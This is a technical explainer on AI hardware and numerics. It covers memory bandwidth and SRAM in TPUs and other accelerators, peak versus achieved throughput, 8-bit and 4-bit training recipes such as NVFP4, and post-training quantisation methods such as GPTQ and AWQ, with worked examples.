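Data-centre chips now use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit in the same package as the processor. The short distance allows thousands of parallel wires, and moving each bit takes less energy than with DDR memory. Jouppi and colleagues modelled the performance of the first TPU, which did not have HBM, and found that four times the memory bandwidth would make applications three times as fast on average, while a faster clock would make little difference. Google's current Ironwood TPU has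 217 times the memory bandwidth of the first.

Designers also put more memory on the chip. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes two Google chips, the 8t for training and the 8i for inference. The 8i has 384 megabytes of SRAM, three times as much as the previous generation, so that more of the KV cache can stay on the chip. The amount of text this memory can hold depends heavily on the model. LLaMA-3.1 405B needs 516 kilobytes of cache per token, so 384 megabytes would hold fewer than 750 tokens, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash needs only 890 bytes per token, so the same memory would hold about 430,000.

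The two chips differ much as the split between prefill and decode would suggest. The 8i has a fifth less peak arithmetic throughput than the 8t and about a third more HBM capacity and bandwidth. Its network also shortens the longest route between any two of 1,024 chips from 16 steps to 7, which matters for mixture-of-experts models because a token's expert may be on any chip. A single design for both jobs would include circuits that sit idle in each, and ServeTheHome notes that these would take chip area and some of the power budget.

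In December 2026, Amazon unveiled a chip that handles only decode and keeps its data in SRAM, while an ordinary Trainium3 processes the prompt. *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (Dotson, 2026) reports that Amazon's model Ergo generates 400 tokens per second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 with both chips. Nvidia similarly offers racks of Groq 3 inference chips to accompany Rubin. However, SRAM takes up a lot of chip area. The 24 megabytes on the first TPU occupied almost a third of the chip, so a large model needs many SRAM-based chips.

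Another kind of circuit skips zeros. Developers can set many of a model's weights to zero with limited damage, and if the zeros follow a fixed pattern, such as two in every four, the chip can store only the other weights and their positions, then multiply them by the matching activations. AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture* lists 671 trillion 16-bit operations per second for ordinary (dense) matrices and 2,517 trillion for sparse ones. The higher figure applies only to models with the pattern, but it can easily end up in comparisons. Nvidia advertises 50 quadrillion FP4 operations per second for inference on Rubin and 35 quadrillion for training, and discloses only in a footnote that the first figure is sparse and the second dense. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* gives both figures without that distinction.

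Phones and laptops contain a small relative of the TPU, the neural processing unit or NPU. A typical NPU has a grid of low-precision multipliers, most often for 8-bit integers, and an on-chip memory that software manages directly. It draws a few watts at most, so a phone can transcribe speech or clean up photographs without running down the battery. Unlike a data-centre chip, it has no large memory of its own and shares the device's main memory with the CPU and GPU. Qualcomm's Snapdragon X Elite, a laptop chip from 2024, has an NPU rated at 45 trillion operations per second and a memory bandwidth of 135 gigabytes per second. That is about 330 operations per byte, close to the H100's ratio at 16 bits, but a laptop can't batch requests from many users to keep the multipliers busy.

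### Four current chips

Speeds in this table are in trillions of operations per second. The specifications come from Nvidia (for Rubin), Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* and AWS. *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026) gives Nvidia's 8-bit and 4-bit ratings and the bandwidth for the RTX PRO 6000, a graphics card for desktop workstations. The card's other entries are also Nvidia's ratings. The last row uses Erdil's formula to calculate the batch size at which arithmetic and memory access take equally long.

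| | Nvidia Rubin | Google Ironwood | Amazon Trainium3 | Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, dense | 4,000 | 2,307 | 671 | about 500 |
| 8-bit, dense | 17,500 | 4,614 | 2,517 | 1,000 |
| 4-bit, dense | 35,000 | none | 2,517 | 2,000 |
| Highest sparse figure | 50,000 (4-bit) | none | 2,517 (16-bit) | 4,000 (4-bit) |
| Memory | 288 GB | 192 GB | 144 GB | 96 GB |
| Bandwidth | 19.2 TB/s | 7.4 TB/s | 4.9 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s |
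| Power | about 2,300 W | about 1,000 W | – | 600 W |
| Best batch size at 8 bits | 456 | 313 | 257 | 279 |

Rubin is 1.7 times as fast as Ironwood at 16 bits and 3.8 times as fast at 8 bits, and it has 2.6 times the bandwidth, so no single ratio describes how the two chips compare. From Trainium2 to Trainium3, Amazon prioritised 8-bit speed, which nearly doubled, and bandwidth, which rose by 70%. Dense 16-bit speed barely changed, from 667 to 671 trillion operations per second.

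The power figures for the two largest chips are unofficial. Tom's Hardware reports 2,300 watts for Rubin, up from the 1,800 that Nvidia first announced. XPU.pub inferred Ironwood's figure from Google's statement that 9,216 chips need nearly 10 megawatts. Nvidia had been aiming for 22 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth on Rubin, but SemiAnalysis expected early shipments to be closer to 20 because memory suppliers were struggling to meet that target.

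### Peak and achieved speed

These speeds are upper limits. Jouppi and colleagues measured six applications that made up 95% of Google's inference work at the time. The applications ran at 2.8 to 86 trillion operations per second, out of a possible 92, and averaged 21.4, or 23% of the peak. The fastest was a convolutional network. Such networks apply the same weights at many positions of their input, and this one used each weight nearly 3,000 times per fetch from memory. The slowest was an LSTM, an older kind of network for text and speech, and the chip spent most of its time on it waiting for weights.

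Speed also depends on how well the matrices fit the array. One of the LSTMs used 600 × 600 matrices, which a 256 × 256 array has to process in nine pieces. Some of those pieces extend past the edges of the matrix, which wastes 39% of the cells' work. A 512 × 512 array would need only four pieces but would waste 66%. Jouppi and colleagues calculated that the larger array would take 32 microseconds instead of 18, because each piece takes four times as long to load.

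The multipliers on current chips run close to their rated speed. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) measured 96–99% of the theoretical peak on tensor cores tested in isolation, and identified memory bandwidth and the delay in starting each program as the bottlenecks. In a copying test, the RTX PRO 6000's memory reached 1,490 of its rated 1,792 gigabytes per second. For whole training runs, Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) cites a range of 20–70% of peak arithmetic performance.

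A specialised chip can be worth buying even if its utilisation is low, because multipliers are cheap and the alternatives may be slower still. The first TPU matched or beat the CPU on all six applications, even where it reached only 3% of its peak. On average, weighted by actual use, it was 29 times as fast as the CPU and 15 times as fast as Nvidia's K80 GPU, although the K80 had no tensor cores and Google ran it without its faster clock setting. Peak figures also don't reflect the TPU's predictable timing, which resulted from having so little control circuitry. On one application, the TPU could run at 80% of its maximum throughput and still answer within the required 7 milliseconds, compared with 42% for the CPU and 37% for the GPU.

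A chip that is mostly idle still uses electricity. At a tenth of full load, the first TPU drew 88% of its full-load power, while the CPU drew 56% of its own. Jouppi and colleagues attribute the TPU's high draw to its short design schedule, which left no time for many energy-saving features.

### What else specialisation costs

A new kind of chip needs new software to translate models into its instructions, and this has held back Nvidia's competitors for years. Google's native support for PyTorch, the framework in which most researchers write models, was still in preview in April 2026, eleven years after the first TPU went into service. *AWS Challenger* reports that software used to be Trainium's great difficulty, but that this has changed. In tests that replayed real coding-agent sessions, Trainium3 delivered more performance per dollar than every other chip except Nvidia's Rubin at all response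 speeds, though its time to first token could still improve. AWS engineers helped check the chip measurements. The result came almost a year after AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025) said the chip was generally available.

Other kinds of computing may gain nothing from these designs. Many physics and climate simulations need FP64, which has 53 significant binary digits. The RTX PRO 6000 is rated at 2,000 trillion FP4 operations per second, but *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* measured 1.85 trillion in FP64, about a thousandth as many. Rubin's FP64 speed of 33 trillion operations per second is no higher than that of the H100 from 2022. The same paper shows that software can partly make up for this by splitting each FP64 number into many FP4 pieces, multiplying the pieces on tensor cores and reassembling the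 result. Nvidia appears to rely on a similar method for Rubin, since an earlier specification reproduced by Wccftech lists 200 trillion operations per second for FP64 matrix multiplication, six times the chip's general FP64 speed. This does not speed up simulations that spend their time on other operations.

Model designs can also change faster than chips. In July 2016, LSTMs accounted for 29% of the first TPU's work. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared a year later and largely replaced them. The TPU's basic layout survived because transformers also consist mostly of matrix multiplication, and because Jouppi and colleagues had aimed for more flexibility than the networks of 2013 required. Changes in model design are a greater risk for circuits with narrower uses. Ironwood has four SparseCores, which speed up irregular lookups in large tables. Google left them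 out of the 8i to make room for a circuit that combines results from different cores during text generation.

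## Training models with 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic

Nvidia rates Rubin at almost nine times as many operations per second in FP4 as in BF16. Training should benefit more from this than text generation does, because the speed of arithmetic usually limits training. But training is also harder to do with so few bits, because rounding errors in one step change the weights that the next step starts from. Generating text leaves the weights unchanged, however imprecise the arithmetic.

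### Why training is harder to quantise than inference

In each training step, the model predicts the next token of a text, and software measures how wrong it was (the loss). The software then calculates the gradients, which are how much the loss would change if each weight were slightly larger. Many gradients are tiny. FP4's largest value is only 12 times its smallest value above zero, so any number below a 24th of the largest in its block rounds to zero. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a test in which Nvidia trained a 30-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens in both NVFP4 and BF16. About three times as many weight gradients were exactly zero in NVFP4 as in BF16.

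Small errors also add up over a long training run. Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model, took almost a million steps to train. If each step's rounding error is as likely to raise a weight as lower it, a million errors typically add up to a thousand times the size of one, but if they all go in the same direction, the total is a million times the size of one. Some failures appear only after hundreds of billions of tokens, when a restart is expensive.

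### One step of mixed-precision training

Each layer needs three matrix multiplications per step. In the toy layer from the first section, suppose the later layers pass back the gradients (1, 0) for the first token and (2, 1) for the second:

```
Forward: activations × weights = output
[ 1  2 ]     [ 2  5 ]     [ 4  11 ]
[ 3  1 ]  ×  [ 1  3 ]  =  [ 7  18 ]

Backward: output gradients × weights (on their side) = input gradients
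[ 1  0 ]     [ 2  1 ]     [ 2  1 ]
[ 2  1 ]  ×  [ 5  3 ]  =  [ 9  5 ]

Backward: activations (on their side) × output gradients = weight gradients
[ 1  3 ]     [ 1  0 ]     [ 7  3 ]
[ 2  1 ]  ×  [ 2  1 ]  =  [ 4  1 ]
```

The input gradients go to the layer before, and the weight gradients determine how this layer's weights change. Mixed-precision training does these three multiplications in a narrow format and most other work in a wider one:

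1. Software makes a low-precision copy of the weights, quantises the activations and multiplies the two. The result comes out in BF16 or FP32.
2. Attention, normalisation and other sensitive operations run in BF16 or FP32.
3. Working back from the last layer, software quantises each layer's output gradients and runs the two backward multiplications.
4. The chips add up the weight gradients from all parts of the batch in FP32.
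5. The optimiser, the program that adjusts the weights, updates two running averages for each weight and uses them to set the size of the change. It applies the change to an FP32 copy called the master weights.

Without master weights, rounding would erase small updates. The BF16 values closest to 1 are 0.996 and 1.008, so a BF16 weight of 1 would round back to 1 after each of a thousand updates of +0.001, whereas an FP32 weight would reach 2.

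The sums of gradients need the same care. Partway through training the 550-billion-parameter model described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia tried to save time by accumulating the output layer's gradients in BF16. Some of those gradients came from extra layers that predict tokens further ahead, and the training recipe multiplied their contribution by 0.05. BF16 can lose an addition smaller than about 1/256 of the running total, so that contribution was almost entirely lost. At around 8 trillion tokens the loss diverged, rising instead of falling. Nvidia restored an earlier copy of the model and returned to FP32 sums, which made training stable again.

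All this FP32 data limits the memory savings. Master weights, gradients and the two running averages take 16 bytes per parameter, while the 4-bit copy takes about half a byte. *Delta-Matching* (2026) mentions two systems that shrink the optimiser's data as well. FP8-LM stores gradients and one running average in 8 bits, and COAT stores both averages that way.

### From FP16 to DeepSeek-V3

FP16 cannot represent positive values below about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so training software had to rescale gradients. BF16's wider range made rescaling unnecessary.

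The H100 introduced FP8 arithmetic in 2022, with twice the peak speed of BF16. *Delta-Matching* reports a practical speed-up of about 1.7 times for the matrix multiplications and less for a whole training run, because attention stays in BF16. The most influential model trained in FP8 was DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024. Nvidia's later FP8 training runs follow DeepSeek's method, which gives each 128 × 128 block of weights and each group of 128 activations or gradients its own scaling factor.

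DeepSeek also had to work around the chip's imprecise addition. *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* (2026) explains that H100-generation tensor cores keep only 13 or 14 fractional bits in the running sum of FP8 products, far fewer than FP32 does. DeepSeek's software therefore moved the partial sums into FP32 registers after every 128 products. Blackwell's tensor cores keep about 25 fractional bits, at least in FP8 without block scales. They also apply block scales in hardware, whereas the H100 needed separate software steps to do so.

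### What 4-bit training adds

When Nvidia quantised every linear layer to NVFP4 and rounded to the nearest value, its models diverged early in training. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* combines four methods to prevent this.

**Stochastic rounding.** Suppose a gradient is 0.1 after scaling. The nearest FP4 value is 0, so ordinary rounding always returns 0. Stochastic rounding chooses randomly between the two neighbouring values, with the nearer one more likely. It returns 0.5 20% of the time and 0 the other 80%. The average is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.1, which equals the original value, so the method is called unbiased. If the gradient stays at 0.1 for 1,000 steps, the true sum is 100. Ordinary rounding gives 0, while stochastic rounding gives 100 on average, with a standard deviation of about 6.

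However, stochastic rounding makes each result less accurate. In this example, its mean squared error is 0.04, compared with 0.01 for ordinary rounding. *Quartet II* (Panferov, Schultheis and colleagues, 2026) found that it raises the error 2.6-fold for normally distributed numbers in NVFP4. Nvidia therefore uses stochastic rounding only for gradients. In a 1.2-billion-parameter model, it stabilised training when applied to gradients but caused divergence when applied to weights or activations.

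**Random Hadamard transforms.** Hadamard rotations spread outliers across a group of numbers, but they can also create an outlier from a regular pattern, turning (6, 6, 6, 6) into (12, 0, 0, 0). Flipping some signs at random first makes this unlikely. For example, (6, −6, 6, 6) becomes (6, 6, −6, 6). Nvidia rotates numbers in groups of 16, and only in the multiplication that produces weight gradients. In the 12-billion-parameter model, groups of 4 raised the loss and groups of 128 lowered it slightly. At 1.2 billion parameters, neither the group size nor the random signs made a noticeable difference.

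**Two-dimensional scaling.** Tensor cores need each block of numbers to run in the direction of the sum. In the toy layer, the forward pass sums down the columns of the weight matrix, so the 2 shares a block with the 1. The backward pass sums along the rows, so the 2 shares a block with the 5. With blocks of two numbers and unrounded scales, the passes use different weights:

| Original weight | Forward pass | Backward pass | One square block for both passes |
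|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 3 | 3.33 |

The gradients are then computed for a slightly different model from the one that made the prediction. Nvidia gives each 16 × 16 square of weights a single scale so that the forward and backward passes use the same values, although more of those values are wrong, as the last column shows. It keeps the usual one-dimensional blocks of 16 for activations and gradients, because finer scales are more accurate and mismatches in activations do less harm.

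Nvidia rotates the inputs to only one multiplication because the other two involve the weights. Rotating the weights differently for each pass would bring back the mismatch that two-dimensional scaling removes.

The last layers of a network are the most sensitive to 4-bit arithmetic. In a 1.2-billion-parameter model, training was stable when the last four blocks of layers were kept in the 16-bit format BF16, but not when the first four were kept in BF16 instead. Nvidia found larger rounding errors in the weight gradients of the last layers, and recommends keeping about 15% of the network in higher precision, mostly at the end.

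### Nvidia's 10-trillion-token run

Nvidia tested this recipe by training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, with an FP8 run for comparison. The model replaces most attention layers with Mamba layers, which summarise earlier text in a fixed amount of memory. The NVFP4 version kept 16% of its linear layers in BF16. Its loss stayed within 1% of the FP8 version's for most of the run. The gap widened to slightly over 1.5% during the last fifth, when Nvidia gradually reduced the learning rate (the size of each weight change).

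| Test | FP8 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 62.62% | 62.58% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 77.36% | 76.57% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 89.08% | 92.27% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 83.32% | 81.48% |
| Multilingual average | 77.93% | 80.24% |
| Programming average | 59.52% | 56.67% |

The differences go in both directions, and Nvidia suspects that noise explains the lower programming score. To see which remedies mattered, Nvidia took a copy of the model at 3.43 trillion tokens and removed the remedies one at a time. Removing stochastic rounding, the rotations or two-dimensional scaling made the loss worse. Training remained stable with only the last four blocks in BF16, so keeping 16% in BF16 was a cautious choice.

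Switching to BF16 near the end of training can close most of the loss gap. A switch at 8.2 trillion tokens brought the loss to the same level as with FP8. Switching only the forward pass cut the gap from 1.5% to 0.5%, with about 6% of the run's total computation in BF16.

This run provides evidence about accuracy but not about speed. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), Nvidia's earlier NVFP4 work simulated the format by rounding numbers to NVFP4 values and converting them back before multiplying. Later Nemotron models use real 4-bit multiplications.

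Closing a 1% gap in loss can take much more training data. Nvidia also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens in both 4-bit formats. The loss was about 1.5% above BF16 in NVFP4 and 2.5% above it in MXFP4, and MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4's loss.

### Better recipes and longer tests

Panferov and colleagues replaced stochastic rounding with MS-EDEN, which rotates the gradients at random, rounds them to the nearest value and then adjusts each block's scale to correct for shrinking or stretching. These corrections are usually below 6%, which is too small for an E4M3 scale to represent accurately, so the method applies stochastic rounding to the scales instead of the individual numbers. The result is still unbiased, and its error is only 4% higher than with ordinary rounding. Their full recipe, Quartet II, puts every linear layer in NVFP4. On models with up to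 1.9 billion parameters, trained on up to 38 billion tokens, it reduced the loss gap to BF16 by 15–25% compared with earlier recipes.

Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, then tested these ideas on larger models. They trained an 8-billion-parameter dense model and a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, on up to a trillion tokens. Starting from Nvidia's 2025 recipe, they made four changes in turn:

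1. They gave the weights one-dimensional scales and quantised them again for the backward pass.
2. They rotated groups of 128 numbers in both backward multiplications, with new random signs throughout training.
3. They used MS-EDEN for gradients and a method called Four Over Six for the other inputs to the backward multiplications.
4. They used Four Over Six in the forward pass too.

Four Over Six, from Cook and colleagues, addresses the wide gap between FP4's two largest values, 4 and 6. It tries scaling each block's largest number to each value and keeps whichever gives the smaller error. Every change improved the loss, and the third helped most. Agrusa and colleagues call the combination Mosaic NVFP4.

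| | 8B dense | 30B mixture-of-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Final training loss above BF16 | under 1.2% | under 0.81% |
| Improvement over the 2025 recipe, in percentage points | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Variation in loss between identical runs | 0.027% | 0.06% |

The improvement in loss is far larger than the variation between runs, but it barely showed in test scores. The two recipes differed by more than the variation between repeated runs in only two of twelve comparisons, both in favour of Mosaic. Average programming scores varied by 6–7% between repeats, so the 5% programming deficit in Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter run could be noise.

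Mosaic still needed high-precision layers. The runs in the table kept the last 15% of the network in BF16. When Agrusa and colleagues quantised every layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, training diverged after 300 billion tokens. A closely related recipe had worked without high-precision layers in Quartet II's smaller, shorter tests.

Weaker recipes also often looked better in short trials, and the ranking did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens. A short test can therefore reveal that a recipe fails immediately, but not which of several stable recipes will give the best model. This weakens the evidence for many proposed methods, including Quartet II, whose original results were at 38 billion tokens. Even the trillion-token runs are short compared with the 25 trillion tokens that Nvidia used for Nemotron 3 Super.

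### How much faster training becomes

On Nvidia's GB200 systems, tensor cores multiply FP4 numbers four times as fast as BF16 numbers, but a whole training run speeds up by much less. Suppose linear layers take 70% of the time in BF16. Making all of them four times as fast would cut the total time to 0.30 + 0.70 ÷ 4 = 0.475 of the original, a speed-up of 2.1. Keeping 15% of those layers in BF16 would reduce the speed-up to 1.8. Quantising the numbers also takes time. Panferov and colleagues measured a speed-up of at most 2.5 for linear layers on Nvidia's B200 chip. With that speed-up, and 15% of the linear layers still in BF16, the whole run in this example would be 1.6 times as fast.

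Measured results are similar. Nvidia's own figure, in *Using NVFP4 Low-Precision Model Training for Higher Throughput Without Losing Accuracy*, is up to about 1.6 times BF16 throughput for low-precision training. Hu (2026), in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, compared several methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with training runs of up to 160 billion tokens:

| Method | Tokens per second per GPU | Speed-up | Final loss above BF16 |
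|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 18,800 | 1 | – |
| Nvidia's NVFP4 software | 27,600 | 1.47 | 1.34% |
| The same, with the last four blocks in BF16 | 27,100 | 1.44 | 0.87% |
| Hu's MXFP4 software | 37,200 | 1.98 | 2.11% |

Keeping four blocks in BF16 reduced speed by only 2% and removed a third of the loss gap. Hu's software is faster mainly because it quantises numbers as it produces them, which avoids extra memory accesses. MXFP4 suits this approach because each scale depends on just 32 numbers, whereas standard NVFP4 needs the largest number in the whole tensor before quantisation can begin.

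The gain over FP8 is smaller. Nvidia used NVFP4 only in the feed-forward layers, which account for most of the arithmetic, and measured speed-ups of 1.31 to 1.35 times for an 8-billion-parameter model and 1.44 to 1.73 times for a 405-billion-parameter model. On GB200, the larger model ran at 2,241 trillion FLOP per second, roughly a quarter of the rated FP4 speed. In FP8 it reached about a third of the rated FP8 speed, so estimates based on peak figures overstate the benefit of moving to FP4.

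Nvidia reports that this speed-up came with no measurable loss of accuracy, but the comparison covered only 10,000 steps. At the batch size used in the 8-billion-parameter speed test, that is about 1.3 billion tokens, far too few by the standard of Agrusa and colleagues. The average loss gap was also 0.026, or about 0.7% of the final loss, which is close to the gap that remained in Agrusa and colleagues' mixture-of-experts model.

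Lower precision could also speed up attention, but attention is sensitive to rounding. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) describes a training run that used NVFP4 for attention's projections and FP8 for one of its internal multiplications. The run processed 11% more tokens per second than with BF16, but its loss was 2.2% higher than BF16's after 100 billion tokens.

A higher loss can cancel part of a speed-up. MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to make up each percentage point of extra loss. If the same rate applied between NVFP4 and BF16, closing a gap of 0.81% would take over a quarter more tokens, and a 1.47-fold speed-up would shrink to about 1.15-fold. That rate comes from one model and two 4-bit formats, so it is only a rough guide. Switching to BF16 near the end of training would probably close the gap with less computation.

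### Released models trained in 4 bits

The best-documented examples come from Nvidia, which has an interest in showing that its NVFP4 format works. Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Super, which has 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active, in NVFP4 for all 25 trillion tokens. Nemotron 3 Ultra has 55 billion active parameters and was trained on 20 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, its training took 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about two-thirds of the estimate for the larger DeepSeek-V4 model.

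"Trained in NVFP4" still leaves a good deal in wider formats. In Nemotron 3 Super, Nvidia kept these parts out of NVFP4:

| Part of the model | Format | Nvidia's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Last 15% of the network | BF16 | stability |
| Attention projections | BF16 | accuracy of the few attention layers |
| Layers that predict several tokens ahead | BF16 | quality of those predictions |
| Projections into and out of the experts | BF16 | negligible effect on speed |
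| Output of Mamba layers | MXFP8 | too many values rounded to zero in NVFP4 |

By the end of training, 7% of Nemotron 3 Super's parameters had weight gradients of exactly zero. Some channels in the expert layers had shrunk towards zero, and Nvidia believes that the 4-bit format NVFP4 sped this up. It is unclear whether this made the model worse in practice. When Nvidia switched a copy of the model to the 8-bit format MXFP8 at 19 trillion tokens, the loss improved, but there was no lasting gain on any test.

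For Nemotron 3 Ultra, Nvidia estimated how much 4-bit training raised the model's loss by switching copies of the model to BF16 after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens. The average gap in loss between these copies and the 4-bit run was below 0.4%. This is weaker evidence than a comparison with a full BF16 run, because each copy had already been trained on trillions of tokens in the 4-bit NVFP4 format.

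Ultra's training diverged again at around 16 trillion tokens, and Nvidia never found the cause. A copy that had switched to BF16 also diverged, so 4-bit rounding at that point was not the cause, though earlier rounding may have left the weights in a worse state. Nvidia went back to 15 trillion tokens, started lowering the learning rate early and ended the run early at 20 trillion.

Newer models can start from weights trained this way. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that Nemotron 3.5 Super starts from the weights of Nemotron 3 Super. The smaller Lightning, by contrast, starts from Nemotron 3 Nano, which Nvidia trained in BF16. DeepSeek has been more cautious. It introduced the 4-bit expert weights in DeepSeek-V4 only after the main training run, according to *DeepSeek-V4*.

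## Shrinking a trained model

A developer who trains a model in 16 bits can shrink it afterwards by storing its weights in fewer bits (quantisation), removing some of them (pruning) or training a smaller model to imitate it (distillation). Post-training quantisation is usually the cheapest option because it needs no retraining and can take minutes or hours on a single GPU.

### Cancelling rounding errors with GPTQ

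The simplest method is to round each weight to the nearest value in the format. This works well at 8 bits, but Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022) found in *GPTQ* that it loses too much accuracy at 3 or 4 bits. Rounding to nearest minimises the error in each weight, but the rest of the model receives only the layer's outputs, where errors in different weights can add up or cancel.

GPTQ runs a small set of sample texts through the model and records the inputs to each layer. It then looks for quantised weights Ŵ that keep the layer's outputs close to the original ones, by minimising

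‖WX − ŴX‖²

where W holds the original weights and X the recorded inputs. The procedure for each layer is:

1. Round the first column of weights, which are all the weights that multiply the layer's first input.
2. Adjust the columns that are still unrounded to cancel as much of the resulting output error as possible.
3. Round the next column, starting from its adjusted values, and repeat.

Suppose an output has the weights 1.4 and 2.3, the format can store only whole numbers, and the sample inputs are (1, 1) and (2, 1). Rounding 1.4 to 1 lowers the output by 0.4 times the first input. Raising the second weight can make up for most of that, because both inputs are positive in each sample. The best increase is 0.4 times the sum of the products of the two inputs (1×1 + 2×1 = 3), divided by the sum of the squares of the second input (1 + 1 = 2), which is 0.6. The second weight becomes 2.9 and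 rounds to 3.

| | Weights | Output for (1, 1) | Output for (2, 1) | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.4 and 2.3 | 3.7 | 5.1 | – |
| Rounding to nearest | 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 1.70 |
| Error compensation | 1 and 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.10 |

The second weight is now 0.7 away from its original value instead of 0.3, yet the squared output error is 17 times smaller. With more than two weights, GPTQ spreads the correction over all the unrounded ones. After rounding weight q, it changes them by

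−(w_q − rounded w_q) ÷ [H⁻¹]_qq × column q of H⁻¹, where H = 2XXᵀ

An older method, Optimal Brain Quantization, used the same rule but separately chose the least harmful weight to round next in each row of the matrix. It took about an hour on an image model with 25 million parameters. Frantar and colleagues found that rounding every row in the same fixed order works almost as well in large layers. All rows can then share the same H⁻¹, so software updates it once per column instead of once per weight. Their method also processes 128 columns at a time before adjusting the rest of the matrix, which reduces memory traffic.

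These changes made it possible to quantise models of about 175 billion parameters to 3 or 4 bits in roughly four hours on one A100 GPU. One of these, OPT-175B, needs about 350 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits. After compression, it fitted on a single 80-gigabyte A100 and generated text about 3.25 times as fast as the 16-bit version.

### Protecting important weights with AWQ

A rounding error in a weight changes the output more if the weight multiplies large activations. Storing those weights in 16 bits would protect them, but chips handle matrices of mixed formats inefficiently. *AWQ* (2023), short for activation-aware weight quantisation, instead multiplies the weights by a factor before rounding and divides the matching activations by the same factor.

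Suppose a weight of 1.4 is multiplied by an activation of 10, again with whole-number steps. The exact product is 14, but rounding the weight to 1 gives 10. If software doubles the weight to 2.8 and halves the activation to 5, the weight rounds to 3 and the product is 15, so the error falls from 4 to 1. On average, this scaling halves the error, because the rounding steps stay the same size while the activation that multiplies the rounding error is half as large.

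In a test of this idea, doubling the important weights cut perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 23.54 to 11.92. Larger factors gave worse results because a weight that grows too much becomes the largest in its block, which raises the block's scale and makes the steps coarser for the other weights.

AWQ therefore searches for a compromise. *Saliency-Aware Regularized Quantization Calibration for Large Language Models* (2026) gives its formula for the factor applied to each input:

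factor = (average activation size)^α ÷ (average weight size)^(1 − α)

Software tries several values of α for each layer and keeps the one that changes the layer's output least. It can build the division of the activations into the preceding normalisation step, so the method adds no work when the model runs, according to *Mixed-Precision Quantization for Language Models* (2025). SmoothQuant, a related method, uses the same rescaling of weights and activations to shrink outliers in the activations, making the activations easier to quantise too.

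### Rotating outliers away

Hadamard rotations spread outliers over a group of numbers before rounding. Software can rotate the weights once, before storing the model, but it may have to rotate the activations while the model runs. *GyRot* (2026) notes that a fast algorithm can rotate n numbers in about n × log₂ n operations instead of n². For a row of 4,096 activations, that is about 49,000 operations instead of 16.8 million.

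Frumkin and colleagues found that rotation improved the average accuracy of MXFP4 models but not of NVFP4 models. In MXFP4, combining rotation with error compensation and their own rule for choosing scales raised accuracy by about 3% over the baseline. Xin, Priyadarshi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery*, give a likely reason for the difference, which is that NVFP4's blocks of 16 already limit the damage from outliers and so leave less for other methods to fix.

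Frumkin and colleagues also got better 4-bit results from rotating groups of 16 or 32 numbers than from rotating whole rows. A whole-row rotation spreads an outlier into every block, including blocks that had none.

Rotation can backfire when one activation is far larger than the others. For example, it turns (12, 0.2, −0.1, 0.1) into (6.1, 5.8, 6.1, 6.0). A 4-bit format rounds all four results to the same value, so the small differences that encoded the other three numbers disappear. *SignRot* (2026) found that tokens with such large activations are rare but substantially increase the error of the layer where they first appear. It flips the signs of selected activations before rotating. On LLaMA3-70B, this averaged 72.73% on reasoning tests, better than SpinQuant, which trains its rotations. Quantising the smaller LLaMA2-7B took 3 minutes with rounding to nearest and 15 with GPTQ.

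### What each kind of quantisation saves

GPTQ and AWQ quantise only the model's weights, so the multiplications still run in 16 bits. The speed-up Frantar and colleagues reported for GPTQ came entirely from reading fewer bytes from memory.

| Quantised part | Memory | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only | Smaller model, fewer bytes to read per token | No saving |
| Weights and activations | Almost the same saving, since activations are short-lived | Faster, if the chip has circuits for the format |
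| KV cache | Less memory per user and per token of text | Usually no saving |

OpenAI's gpt-oss models have 4-bit weights but 16-bit activations. One version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano uses NVFP4, a 4-bit format, for both. This can double the arithmetic speed on Blackwell chips, according to Nvidia's *Enable NVFP4 Inference for Nemotron with Quantization-Aware Distillation*. The extra speed helps mostly with long prompts and large batches.

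Activations are harder to quantise than weights because the model computes new ones for every token. Software can take hours to choose the best rounded values for the weights, but it has to round activations in a fraction of a millisecond. It either calculates a scale from the current activations or uses one the developer set in advance from sample texts.

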